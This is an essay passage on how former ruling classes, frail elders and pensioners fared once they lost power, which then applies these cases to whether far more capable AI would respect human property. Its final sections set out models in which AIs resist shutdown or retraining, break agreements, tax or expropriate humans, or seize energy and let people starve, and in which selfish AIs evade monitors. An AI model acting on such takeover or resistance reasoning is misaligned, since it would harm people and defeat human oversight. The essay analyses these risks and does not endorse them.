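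A strong elite might have used its money and connections to keep taxes low without any constitution. Albertus and Menaldo (2013) found that between 1972 and 2008 democracy led to more redistribution only where elites were politically weak during the transition. The book's results hold after accounting for whether the old regime was a military, one-party or personal dictatorship, but no statistic captures all of a departing elite's influence. Some of the measured effect is therefore probably due to the influence of the elites who wrote the constitutions rather than to the constitutions themselves.

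### South Africa and Zimbabwe

South Africa's white minority negotiated the end of its rule while it still controlled the army. Under the transition agreement, the National Party, which had imposed apartheid, shared power with the African National Congress after the first democratic election in 1994, and white soldiers, police and civil servants kept their jobs. Albertus and Menaldo treat the country as a leading example of democracy on the old elite's terms.

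The property clause of the 1996 constitution is less one-sided than this suggests. An assembly elected by all adults wrote it, although within principles the parties had negotiated beforehand. The clause lets the state expropriate property in the public interest, which explicitly includes land reform. Compensation must be "just and equitable", and the factors considered include market value and how the current or earlier owners acquired the land.

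In 1994 the ANC planned to transfer 30 per cent of white-owned farmland within five years, but more than two decades later it had transferred less than 10 per cent. A government audit in 2017 found that white people, about 8 per cent of the population, owned 72 per cent of the farmland held by individuals. Daily Maverick, a South African news site, attributes this in large part to the constitution. But in 2017 a panel appointed by Parliament's leaders and chaired by former president Kgalema Motlanthe concluded that corruption, lack of political will and poor administration had been more serious obstacles than the need to compensate owners. The government had also spent less than 1 per cent of its budget on land reform. White owners therefore kept their land partly because the government made little use of the powers it already had.

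In 2021 the ANC tried to amend the constitution to allow expropriation without payment, but won only 204 votes, short of the 267 it needed. In January 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa signed an Expropriation Act that works within the constitution's existing property clause. It allows the state to pay nothing where that would be just and equitable, for example if an owner has abandoned land or is holding it only to profit from a rise in its price. The Democratic Alliance, the ANC's largest coalition partner, went to court the following month to have the Act struck down. President Trump cut American aid and offered white Afrikaners refuge in the United States. He acted before South Africa's government had taken any land under the new law, so his measures were more a warning than a punishment.

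Zimbabwe's white farmers also had constitutional protection. The 1979 independence settlement guaranteed for ten years that the government would take farmland only in limited circumstances and pay for it promptly. The guarantee expired in 1990, but large-scale seizures began only in 2000. That February, President Robert Mugabe lost a referendum on a new constitution, and many white farmers had supported the opposition. His party, which held nearly every seat in Parliament, then amended the old constitution to deny compensation for the land itself. Over the next few years, the state and its supporters took most of the country's roughly 4,500 large commercial farms.

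The farmers were still producing much of Zimbabwe's export income, and harvests fell steeply after they left. Olson's settled ruler, who expects to stay in power, would have spared them, but a president who feared losing the next election had reason to want land he could give to supporters immediately. Outside enforcement also failed, because Zimbabwe ignored a regional court's 2008 ruling for the farmers and the neighbouring governments then suspended the court.

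Zimbabwe wanted to restore relations with foreign lenders, and in 2020 it agreed to pay the farmers $3.5 billion for buildings, irrigation and other improvements, though not for the land. It did not have the money. In April 2025 it announced payments to the first 378 farmers under the deal. They received $3.1 million in cash, 1 per cent of the $311 million it owed them, and government bonds for the rest. The samurai's experience suggests that the value of this compensation depends mainly on what happens to the bonds.

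### Two claims that outlived their regimes

Some former ruling families kept a claim on the state for much longer. Moctezuma II ruled the Aztec empire when the Spanish arrived in 1519. After the conquest, Hernán Cortés granted the town of Tacuba and its tribute to Moctezuma's daughter Isabel, and the Spanish crown later paid pensions to his descendants. The family was useful because Spain could present its rule as inherited from a lawful emperor. Mexico had no such need after it became independent in 1821, yet it continued the pensions until the early 1930s. India's princes, by comparison, drew theirs for just over twenty years. The Mexican payments cost little and the family posed no threat, but that may be a better explanation of why nobody stopped the payments than of why anyone made them. The pension is also famous because it lasted, and most descendants of Aztec nobles had nothing like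 it.

The Hohenzollerns, who had ruled Prussia and then Germany, lost the throne in 1918 but kept some of their property. In a 1926 referendum, 14.5 million Germans, the great majority of those who voted, supported expropriating the former princes without compensation, but the measure failed because it needed the support of half the electorate. Prussia and the family then agreed to divide the palaces, land and art. After 1945 the Soviet occupiers confiscated the family's estates in eastern Germany. A 1994 law offered some compensation for such losses, except to people who had substantially supported the Nazis, and historians argued over whether the last crown prince had done so. In 2023 the family dropped its lawsuits over the confiscated property. In May 2025 the government announced a settlement of the remaining dispute, which placed thousands of disputed works of art in a non-profit foundation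 and kept them in public museums. The family kept its right to negotiate for more than a century, but most of the disputed property stayed with the public.

### What separated the outcomes

All these classes had lost their power, so weakness alone cannot explain why some kept much more than others. The outcome depended more on what their successors still needed when setting the terms. Japan's new government needed the lords to give up their domains peacefully. The Bolsheviks needed the peasants, who wanted the nobles' land. Britain's peers belonged to a larger group of wealthy people, and a government could not easily write special rules for them without alarming the rest. Zimbabwe's farmers were a small and visible minority, and Mugabe could tell other owners that only land taken by colonists was at stake.

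Ideology and war also contributed to the different outcomes. The Russian and Chinese confiscations took place during or after civil wars, and both governments rejected private landholding in principle. Japan also had a civil war, but it was short and samurai led the winning side. There are too few cases to tell how much a buyout depends on the victors belonging to the same class as the people they are buying out.

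Even British peers, the most fortunate of these classes, became poorer relative to the rest of the country. The average peer has £15 million, about three-quarters of the early twentieth-century peak of £20 million. British income per person has grown roughly fivefold since that peak, so a peer would need about £100 million to be as rich relative to everyone else as before. By that measure, peers have kept about 15 per cent of their wealth. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* likewise finds that peers have returned to Victorian levels of wealth in real terms but not in relative ones. The AI researcher Beren Millidge's comparison of future humans with aristocrats depends on this difference between absolute and relative wealth.

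A fixed payment shrinks relative to a growing economy even if it is always paid in full. If a family's income only keeps pace with prices while the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, the family's share of the economy halves in 35 years and falls to about a seventh of its original size in a century. Most samurai bonds and pensions did worse because they did not keep pace even with prices. To keep its share, a former ruling class has to reinvest enough for its income to grow as fast as the economy, or hold a claim that grows with the economy. The annuity in the Anishinaabe's Robinson treaties was meant to be a claim of the second kind, within limits.

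## Cross-cultural surveys of how societies treat elders who no longer produce

The grandchildren of Chinese landlords could recover part of their family's position through schooling, but an old woman who can no longer gather food or keep up with her camp will not recover, and the people who feed her know it. She has less left to offer than any prince or banker. Anthropologists have compared how dozens of societies treated people like her. Modern governments have also promised pensions in writing to people too old to work.

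### How researchers count customs

The surveys start from ethnographies, in which anthropologists, missionaries and officials described the peoples they lived among. The Human Relations Area Files, an archive founded at Yale, index these accounts by subject, so a researcher can look up every passage about old age in a given society. The researcher picks societies from different regions, draws up categories such as "respected", "abandoned" and "killed", and records which of these treatments the passages mention.

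Leo Simmons published the first large survey of old age in 1945, covering 71 peoples who lived by hunting and gathering, herding or farming. His later summary, *Aging in Primitive Societies*, reports that nearly a third of these peoples had a custom of killing old people. Abandonment was also fairly frequent, and he thought it was often the only choice for a group that had to keep moving.

Anthony Glascock and Susan Feinman published another survey in 1981, using the archive's sample of 60 societies. Sokolovsky, in *Status of Older People*, reports that Glascock found that about a fifth of societies killed old people and 84 per cent treated them unsupportively in some way. The Union of International Associations' database gives lower figures. Of the 95 societies compared, 13 killed infirm old people and 9 abandoned them. The database does not identify the study, so these figures deserve less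 weight.

Gaps in the accounts could produce differences of this size. Suppose 12 of 60 ethnographies report killing, 28 report that it did not happen, and 20 never mention it. The share is 20 per cent if the researcher counts those 20 as cases without killing, and 30 per cent if they are left out.

### Healthy elders and frail ones

Sokolovsky reconciles the 84 per cent figure with the many reports of respect for elders by explaining that societies seldom treated all old people alike and often combined support with practices that hastened death. People distinguished elders who could still function from those who struggled with basic tasks, and most of those they killed or left to die were in the second group.

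Simmons found that societies everywhere distinguished elders who were still useful from those who were not, though at different ages. One name for the later period was the "useless stage". Few people reached it and almost none stayed in it for long, so most societies had little experience of supporting a helpless person for years. Güth, McMillan and Battegay (2025), in *Uncovering the "Hidden" Relationship Between Old Age Assisted Dying and the Ancient Concept of Senicide*, likewise trace the killing of elders to a judgement, sometimes made by the elders themselves, that they no longer contribute.

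According to Simmons, many old people asked their relatives to leave them behind or kill them, and some insisted on choosing which child would do it. Consent is hard to judge when everyone expects it, and when the relatives who carried out the killing may also have been the anthropologist's source. Simmons found reports that such a death brought distinct honour in only about half of the societies that killed elders.

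These surveys don't measure how likely a frail elder was to be killed, because a society gets the same code whether its families killed elders every winter or only in famines. Some reports may also be false. In 1918 a writer described villagers in eastern Serbia killing aged parents with an axe while their neighbours watched, but this custom is now usually regarded as a legend. Neighbouring peoples may have copied customs from one another, in which case 71 societies provide fewer than 71 independent observations. Many of the observers also arrived after colonial rule had disrupted the communities they described.

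Despite these problems, the contrast between the treatment of healthy and frail elders is more reliable than any of the percentages. A general tendency among outsiders to exaggerate killing would not explain why the reported victims were so often helpless.

### What elders still supply

Most people these surveys class as old were still producing. In tribal societies, old age often began at around forty, when a person's role changed. *The importance of elders* (Davison and Gurven, 2022) estimates that a hunter-gatherer at age 50 still has 24 per cent of their lifetime food production ahead of them, compared with 2 per cent for a chimpanzee.

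Hooper, Gurven and colleagues (2015), in *Inclusive fitness and differential productivity across the life course determine intergenerational transfers*, measured who fed whom among the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. They followed 1,254 people for an average of 14 months. From their late twenties through their sixties, adults produced much more food than they ate. Grandfathers in their sixties gave their grandchildren about 337 more calories a day than they received from them. Mothers did not clearly receive more from their children than they gave until their seventies. A Tsimane' family that treats a 65-year-old grandfather well is therefore caring for someone who still provides it with food.

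Elders also minded children, kept fires burning through the night and guarded stores. Simmons cites an Inca law under which old people unfit for other work served as scarecrows. Where nobody could write, old people held much of what a community knew about its rituals, its land and its past disputes.

Baker and Jacobsen (2024), in *Cultural Transmission, Property Rights, and Treatment of the Elderly*, turned Simmons's data into numerical scores. Good treatment correlated with elders' productive work (0.38) and with their role as advisers (0.43), which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in treatment. The influence may run both ways, since people are more likely to consult elders they already respect. Changes over time are stronger evidence that elders' usefulness affects their treatment. According to the textbook chapter *The Perception and Experience of Aging*, elders among the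 San of southern Africa lost status after their people had to move to farms and ranches, where the elders' knowledge was less useful.

Sokolovsky reports that elders who controlled administration and advice tended to be treated well, but that a reputation for magical powers could put elders in danger. Most of the people burned for witchcraft in Europe between the thirteenth and sixteenth centuries were middle-aged or older women. Their neighbours believed these women could do harm, and the women could not defend themselves.

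### The Ache

The Ache of eastern Paraguay lived entirely by hunting and gathering until the 1970s. Walker, Hill and colleagues found in *Age-dependency in hunting ability among the Ache of eastern Paraguay* that men hunted best well after their strength had peaked. An ageing hunter could therefore be worth more to his band than a stronger young man.

The anthropologists Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado described a much harsher attitude to the frail in their 1996 book on the Ache. One man told them that he used to kill old women, even his own aunts. The Ache moved camp often, so an old woman who could not walk was a heavy burden.

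The Ache, however, were unusually violent. *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* (Hill, Hurtado and Walker, 2007) reports that violence caused about 55 per cent of Ache deaths before peaceful contact with outsiders, against 3 to 7 per cent among three other foraging peoples. Violence alone doesn't explain the killing of elders. Among the Hiwi of Venezuela, violence caused a quarter of deaths between the ages of 40 and 79, but Hill and colleagues attribute most killings of adults to sexual rivalry, revenge and ranchers who wanted land.

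### Pensions as promises to people past work

Some writers on AI compare humanity's future income to a pension, which is owed to people who have already done their part. Many state pensions are *pay-as-you-go*, meaning that the government pays this year's pensions from this year's contributions. If workers contribute 20 per cent of their wages and there are three workers for every pensioner, the average pension can be 60 per cent of the average wage. With only two workers per pensioner, either pensions fall to 40 per cent or contributions rise to 30 per cent. Pensioners in such a scheme own no fund, so they depend on younger people to keep up the kind of contract that Samuelson and Hammond modelled.

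In 2010 Greece could no longer borrow from private lenders and turned to other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund, which demanded spending cuts. Greece had paid pensions in fourteen instalments a year, one each month plus two extra. It reduced the two extra payments in 2010. From 2013 it abolished them and also cut monthly pensions above €1,000. The table combines these two measures.

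| Monthly pension | Cut in monthly pension | Loss of yearly income, including the two extra payments |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €1,000 | None | 14% |
| €1,000–1,500 | 5% | 19% |
| €1,500–2,000 | 10% | 23% |
| €2,000–3,000 | 15% | 27% |
| Over €3,000 | 20% | 31% |

Other cuts between 2010 and 2012 took more from larger pensions. In 2015 Greece's highest administrative court ruled the 2012 cuts unconstitutional but did not order repayment for earlier years. In 2020 the government paid back about €1.4 billion for the eleven months after the ruling. Private investors had lost 53.5 per cent of the face value of their Greek bonds in 2012, while the European Central Bank's holdings were exempt. Greece still needed the central bank's support, and could no longer borrow from private investors anyway.

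Detroit had set aside too little money for its pensions when it went bankrupt in 2013. Michigan's constitution protects pensions that public employees have already earned, but a federal judge ruled that bankruptcy law allowed the city to cut them. Under the plan he approved in 2014, retired general employees lost 4.5 per cent of their pensions and all future cost-of-living increases. Some also had to return excess interest on savings accounts, which could bring the total cut to 20 per cent. Retired police officers and firefighters, most of whom had no federal Social Security pension from their city work, kept their full basic pensions and a little under half of their yearly increases. The city cut what it owed for retirees' health care by about 90 per cent.

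The lost increases will cost general retirees more than the 4.5 per cent cut. Yearly rises of 2.25 per cent of the original amount would have turned a pension of $1,000 a month into $1,450 after twenty years. The retiree will instead receive $955, about a third less, and inflation will reduce what that buys.

The retirees voted for these terms, but rejecting them would have meant a cut of up to 27 per cent for general employees, so the renegotiation was forced. Charitable foundations, the state and the city's art museum had promised about $816 million over twenty years to limit the pension cuts and save the museum's collection from sale. Some of the city's lenders recovered only about 13 cents on the dollar. If Detroit had cared only about future borrowing, it should have favoured lenders over people who would never work for it again. Sympathy for the retirees probably explains much of the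 difference, especially since outsiders paid for part of their protection.

### Why people support the old

Kinship is the most obvious explanation. Under Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, natural selection favours helping a relative if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is how much the help raises the recipient's reproduction and *c* is how much it lowers the helper's. For both a child and a parent, *r* is one half. Giving food that lowers the helper's reproduction by 1 and raises a child's by 4 passes the test, because half of 4 is more than 1. Giving the same food to a frail mother who will have no more children and cannot help with grandchildren fails, because *b* is close to zero. The rule fits the flow of Tsimane' food from old to young, but it does not explain why anyone feeds helpless elders, though affection may lead people to do so anyway. Kinship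 is also not always enough to protect elders, since the Ache man killed his aunts, and support does not always depend on it, since pension systems support strangers.

Elders' property might matter more. Simmons stresses that an owner needs no physical strength if the community enforces ownership. Even peoples with few possessions sometimes reserved food for the old, as the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari did by treating ostrich eggs as too dangerous for the young. Yet Baker and Jacobsen found almost no correlation (0.05) between good treatment of elders and a score for property rights, trade and money. That score describes whole societies, so it cannot show whether rich elders fared better than poor ones in the same society. The effect of property is also hard to isolate, because Rudmin (2006) found that measures of private ownership, including the rights of the aged, were associated with 46 other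 features in Simmons's data. And property protects a frail owner only if others are willing to defend it, and their willingness is part of what needs explaining.

Votes cannot explain the support that elders received in societies without elections. They may not explain modern pensions either, since the economists Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin found in 2004 that democracies spent about as much on pensions as otherwise similar nondemocracies. Greece's roughly 2.7 million pensioners, about a quarter of the population, could not prevent the pension cuts when the government needed foreign lenders more urgently than it needed their votes. Their numbers may have helped protect the smallest pensions, but concern about poverty may have helped too.

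People may also support the old because they expect to be old themselves. This would help explain support for old people who have no property and for strangers, whose support kinship does not explain. But the same expectation can also sustain abandonment. Simmons describes old people who urged their relatives to abandon them and explained that they had done the same to their own parents. They had followed the rule as young adults and accepted it when their turn came, much as workers pay into pensions and later draw them. Players in laboratory games seldom invented a rule of support on their own, so what a society teaches its young may determine which rule they follow.

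Simmons thought that people have to learn to respect the old. In Baker and Jacobsen's data, good treatment had its highest correlation, 0.45, with beliefs that old people were heroes, powerful spirits or friends of children. However, an ethnographer who admired a people's respect for its elders may have been more likely to record both the flattering beliefs and the good treatment.

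## Arguments and models that apply these precedents to AI

In 2009, the economist Robin Hanson argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that people who live off their savings while machines do all the work would be in much the same position as pensioners. Most of the experts at a workshop he had just attended agreed that future robots must have the right values, but he thought good law mattered more. He argued that someone who has to move abroad looks for a country where they can prosper without fear of theft, rather than judging countries by their citizens' answers to surveys about values. In his view, while robots are about as capable as people, we should want them to be law-abiding trading partners. Once they are far more capable, we will have few skills to sell and should choose as a retiree would, looking for low prices and neighbours who respect property. Hanson thought that in such a rich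 world our "retirement income" would buy a comfortable place.

This depends on robots applying the same law to humans as they apply among themselves, and Hanson did not explain why they would. Retirees abroad benefit from laws that local workers want for themselves, since many of those workers own homes and expect to retire too. A reader replied that engineers who could make robots obey the law could presumably give them other values.

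### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Today an AI is its owner's property. Owners who discover that an AI has goals different from their own will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI will have a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so in the model both attack.

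A contract not to fight would not help, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it and nobody to sue. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than a successful attack.

That sum ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just raise the number of trades required. But if the discount factor is too low, no number of trades is enough. An endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth 3 / (1 − *δ*) today, which reaches 5,000 only if *δ*, the discount factor from one trade to the next, is at least 0.9994. If the parties trade every day, that is about 0.80 a year, which a fairly patient party would meet, but hardly anyone would meet the threshold if they traded once a year. The trading must also have no known end. Even then, mutual attack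 remains an equilibrium, because neither side gains by staying peaceful alone. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help both sides expect peace.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. However, this evidence comes from a case where both groups still had something to sell.

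Because of comparative advantage, humans might have something to sell even if AIs did every job better. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of legal work, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. An AI might likewise pay people to maintain its computers so that it could spend its own time on more valuable work.

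Whether an AI gains from trading with people depends on what it is short of. If it is short of computer chips, hiring people saves chips, because people don't need them to live. If it is short of energy, keeping people alive uses energy that the AI could use more productively itself, so it would do better to seize the power supply and let them starve. People could also sell land and materials, but only until they ran out. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI rights would not protect humans whose labour had become worthless. They also exclude from their argument the most powerful AIs, which may need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them.

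### The fear of being next

Assadi tries to explain why even those AIs might leave human property alone. He imagines people living entirely on income from land and shares while AIs, which also own property, do all the work. If some AIs robbed the humans, the others would fear for their own property and would work and invest less, leaving the robbers with less to buy.

Assadi compares the humans to Alaskans, whose state contains about $1 trillion of property, excluding federal land. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. Assadi thinks they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because making everyone's property insecure would damage the economy. As a warning, he cites Soviet Russia after 1918, where the government nationalised industry and seized peasants' crops. In episode 48 of the podcast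 AXRP, a 2026 interview with the AI researcher Daniel Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent.

Neither example shows what happens when a government takes property only from idle owners. Alaskans work, vote and have relatives in other states. The Bolsheviks took property from people who were producing, during a civil war that would have reduced output anyway. When Lenin allowed some private property again, his government did not return the nobles' estates. It could reassure producers without compensating the old landowners.

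Assadi's examples of conquest have a similar weakness, because the conquerors still needed the royal families involved. He cites Indian royal houses that kept their lands until 1948 and the Aztec royal family, which joined the Spanish nobility. He says himself in the AXRP interview that ennobling the Aztec royals made Mexico easier to run. Mexico's pensions to Moctezuma's descendants would support his argument better, because they continued for a century after the family had stopped being useful.

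Assadi also argues that the United States acted against its own interests when it expelled the Cherokee, because other tribes could no longer trust it and fought harder. Yet the government kept obtaining treaties on harsh terms. Assadi prefers Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, under which tribes would adopt modern farming and give up the land they no longer needed in partly forced sales. He estimates that they would have needed perhaps a tenth of their land. He calls this policy economically rational, though not necessarily just, and suggests that the tribes might have ended up better off. An AI could follow the same policy towards humans, taking most of what they own but leaving them some secure property.

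Assadi has a commercial interest in the subject because he is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI laboratories.

### Owners who produce nothing

In the AXRP interview, Filan objects that AIs could instead protect only those who do useful work. An AI with a job would then have no reason to worry when others robbed the humans.

Assadi replies that today's AIs will become obsolete too. Suppose that after humans stop working, there are weak, medium and strong AIs, all with jobs. Better models will eventually replace the weak ones, which will then be as idle as the humans, with savings to lose. A rule that lets workers rob the idle would then threaten the weak AIs as well. This argument is Hammond's "cooperative egoism" with obsolescence in place of old age. It has the same weakness, because it depends on later AIs remembering the rule and applying it.

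Humans would also be safer with a smaller share of wealth, as long as AIs saw theft from humans as a sign that they could be next. Suppose that AIs own 90 per cent of all wealth and could take the other 10 per cent without a fight. They would lose on average if the theft also gave each AI more than a 10 per cent chance of later losing everything. If humans owned only 1 per cent, an extra risk of just over 1 per cent would be enough to deter the AIs. But if AIs saw humans as a special case, the theft would add no risk, and even 1 per cent would be worth taking.

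Filan suggests that engineers could design AIs to be easy to upgrade, so they never became obsolete. Assadi answers that people might be upgradable too, and that even AIs safe from obsolescence would depend on others that were not. Filan then imagines a workforce with no humans, in which 60 per cent are the best possible AIs and 40 per cent are weaker ones. If the best AIs robbed the humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. The best AIs could then destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs could wreck those computers first, and that small models may always be the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work.

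Filan also worries about a chain reaction, in which one theft gives other AIs less reason to hold back. He supposes that each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of taking human property. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would is about 63 per cent. Assadi finds this "somewhat concerning" but says AIs might police one another. He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. Much of the risk comes from the possibility that a single AI quickly outgrows all the others, since there would then be no fellow owners for it to alarm by taking human property.

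### Trust among AIs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect AIs to break their agreements with humans. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they treat the broken treaties with Native Americans as the last round of a repeated game, when a player no longer gains by keeping its word. To take the Black Hills, the United States broke its treaty with the Sioux before it had defeated them, so this case fits their reading only if the last round begins when the stronger party foresees its partner's decline.

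Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AIs could come to trust one another without including humans. If so, they could respect one another's property and still rob us. Assadi doubts that AIs will be able to trust one another so completely. They could show each other their internal workings, but neural networks are so opaque that this might prove little. They could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI designed to enforce an agreement, but one side might hide a flaw in it.

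But AIs would not need to trust one another completely to exclude humans. European empires distrusted one another but spared each other's colonies while conquering Africans and Asians. American settlers likewise had enforceable titles to land that their government had taken from tribes.

Assadi thinks such a line will be harder to draw if AIs develop gradually and work in the same organisations as people. He observes that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't rob him, because they share a legal system. But Amazon doesn't control the courts and police that protect the seller, whereas AIs that did all useful work might.

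### Losing a share without being robbed

Humans could also keep all their legal rights and still end up owning an insignificant share of wealth. Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that owning capital would not protect people from this, and compared human owners to aristocrats whose share of national wealth shrank although nobody had robbed them. Assadi partly agrees, predicting in the AXRP interview that AIs will eventually control most property because they will earn higher wages than humans and invest their earnings.

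Suppose humans begin with 90 per cent of all wealth and AIs with 10 per cent. Human wealth grows by 5 per cent a year after spending, and AI wealth by 10 per cent. A century later, humans are more than 130 times as rich as they were, but they own only 8 per cent of the total.

Whether humans would be worse off depends on what they need to buy. People a hundred times richer could afford far more software and medicine, but they would have to compete with much richer AIs for land and energy. Mohseni points out that an AI able to outbid humans for these could leave them with less than they had before, without any violence. This lawful decline could be as dangerous as theft, and a law against expropriation would not prevent it, because the AI would have paid for everything it acquired.

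### An AI that gains by taxing people

Thompson assumes that a superintelligence cares nothing for human welfare and wants something people own, such as zinc. He begins with humans who can punish theft, and shows that the threat works if they would lose less by punishing it than by being robbed. He then makes the AI too strong to punish, but lets people take some of their production to a rival AI. Finally, he removes the rivals, so people have nowhere else to go. Even then, a patient AI may prefer to tax them rather than take everything, like Olson's stationary bandit.

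The same test applies with or without rivals. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, *s* what it gets each year after people have fled or cut production, and *T* what it can take every year without driving them to do so. Restraint pays if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If total theft yields 100 in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, while moderate taxation yields 40 every year, the AI gains nothing by choosing theft over taxation when its discount factor is at least 2/3.

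Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, humans cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient, since it could keep backup copies of itself and live indefinitely. Some researchers propose building AIs that care only about the near future, because such AIs might be less inclined to seek power. Thompson warns that short-sightedness could make a powerful AI more predatory.

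Thompson finds some protection even against an AI that gets only one chance to steal. People can produce just enough for themselves until the AI pays in advance for more. He takes this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's research on banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

Nearly all these protections fail if human output is worthless to the AI. Suppose the AI can mine zinc more cheaply itself but still wants the land and metal that people already own, worth 50 to it. Taxing their work yields nothing, so *T* and *s* are both 0 and *S* is 50. The test becomes 50*δ* ≥ 50, which fails for any discount factor below 1, however patient the AI is. Rival AIs have no reason to compete for people who produce nothing they want, and people gain no leverage by refusing to work. Only punishment could still deter theft, but Thompson assumes the AI is too strong to be punished.

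Thompson expects human output to keep some value because of comparative advantage, but that argument fails if the AI is short of energy. He briefly considers a self-sufficient AI and says it would have little reason to steal. It might still harm people as a side effect of its work, and they could pay it to be more careful. But an AI that needs no human labour could still want the land people live on, and people could not pay an AI that wanted nothing from them.

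### How much leverage humans would need

Mohseni asks whether a peaceful bargain would leave people as well off as they were before AI. In his model, humans start with a fixed stock of resources and then divide it with an AI. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for humans, humans need only a tenth of the stock to live as well as before.

An AI that does not care about people will give up resources only in return for the support they provide, such as labour and infrastructure. It will not give up a larger fraction of the resources than the fraction of its output that it would lose without that support. Trade alone can therefore secure a tenth of the resources for humans only if the AI would otherwise lose more than a tenth of its output, assuming the support itself takes less than a tenth of the resources to maintain. The AI's total output makes no difference, because greater capability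 increases what it gets with and without cooperation in the same proportion.

Humans may also be able to damage the AI if bargaining fails. Mohseni shows that this ability adds to their leverage. The table applies his result to the tenfold example.

| Output the AI would lose without human support | Further output humans could destroy | Most the AI would give up | Could humans get more than a tenth? |
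|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 30% | Yes |
| 5% | 0% | 5% | No |
| 5% | 8% | 13% | Yes |
| 0% | 8% | 8% | No |
| 0% | 20% | 20% | Yes |

"Yes" means only that such a bargain is possible. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer just enough to keep people working, or more if they could otherwise do better by refusing. If that took 4 per cent of the resources, people would be about half as well off as before AI, by Mohseni's measure of welfare. Competition between AIs for human help would raise the human share, up to the most that an AI would give up. Competition between humans would lower it, because groups that can supply the same thing would undercut one another until each got no more than it would have had without a deal. A small group that controlled something irreplaceable, such as chip production, could bargain well for itself, but other people would depend on that group's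 generosity.

Humans' threat to destroy an AI's output weakens if the output grows and the damage they can do does not. Suppose humans can destroy 20 units of output. That is 20 per cent when the AI produces 100 units but only 2 per cent when it produces 1,000, which is no longer enough to secure a 10 per cent share. But if resources had meanwhile become a hundred times as productive for humans, they would need only a 1 per cent share, which the threat could still secure. Salib and Goldstein mention that humans might build a "dead hand" system, which would destroy resources an AI wanted if the AI seized power.

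The model also helps clarify the disagreement with Assadi. If robbing humans would frighten other AIs so much that the robber lost more than a tenth of its output, humans could keep their tenth even with nothing to offer and no weapons. This loss would grow with the AI economy, whereas the damage humans could inflict might not. Mohseni treats all AIs as a single party when he derives this result, so there are no other AIs to frighten, and Assadi's claim remains open. Mohseni does accept that laws could protect people by making AIs lose more from conflict. But somebody has to enforce those laws, and if the enforcer is an AI, people depend on what it cares about.

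Without any leverage, humans stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. If the AI needs no human support, has all the bargaining power, and could produce 10 units of what it wants from the whole stock of resources, it would have to give human welfare more than 73 per cent of the weight in its decisions for humans to stay as well off. If it could produce 1,000 units, the figure would be 99.6 per cent. The exact percentages depend on the units, and the required weight does not keep rising if resources become more productive for humans just as quickly.

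Such care might not last, because AIs that leave less to humans have more to expand with. Suppose that caring AIs leave people 10 per cent of their resources, while monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and take 15 per cent of what they have. The selfish AIs lose 7.5 per cent on average, which is less than the caring ones give away, so the selfish ones spread. The penalty might also weaken if the monitors were AIs and some turned selfish.

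Mohseni assumes that human leverage will disappear and proves what would follow. His premises are that more capable AIs will need people less, have less to fear from them relative to what they produce, bargain better and be able to hurt them more. The claim that AIs must be almost perfectly aligned also assumes that their use for resources keeps outgrowing ours. Any of these premises could be false. New kinds of work might keep people necessary, or AIs might get all they want without touching anything people own. In the second case, people would keep what they had before AI, even though neither side needed the other.

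Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI still depends on people for labour, chips and electricity, as well as how capable it has become. He also advises binding AIs to future terms while humans can still halt the development of more independent AIs, because AIs would have more bargaining power in any later agreement. But whatever enforces those terms would have to keep working against AIs that may by then be clever enough to defeat it.

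## How far human precedents carry over to far more capable AI

Weaker parties have sometimes bound a stronger partner in advance, as the East India Company's shareholders did in 1833 and Ngāi Tahu did with its relativity clause. Both sides in those cases were human and used the same courts. AI may come to exceed people in ability by more than any human group has exceeded another. It would also differ from past conquerors in other ways, some of which favour humans.

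### Tasmania

Aboriginal Tasmanians had lived apart from the rest of humanity for roughly 10,000 years when the British settled the island in 1803. Estimates of their number range from 3,000 to 15,000. In the 1820s colonists spread sheep across Aboriginal hunting grounds, and the Tasmanians fought back with spears against muskets. The war killed more than 200 colonists and, by most historians' estimates, 600 to 900 Aboriginal people. Most specialists reject Keith Windschuttle's 2002 count of only about 120 Aboriginal deaths.

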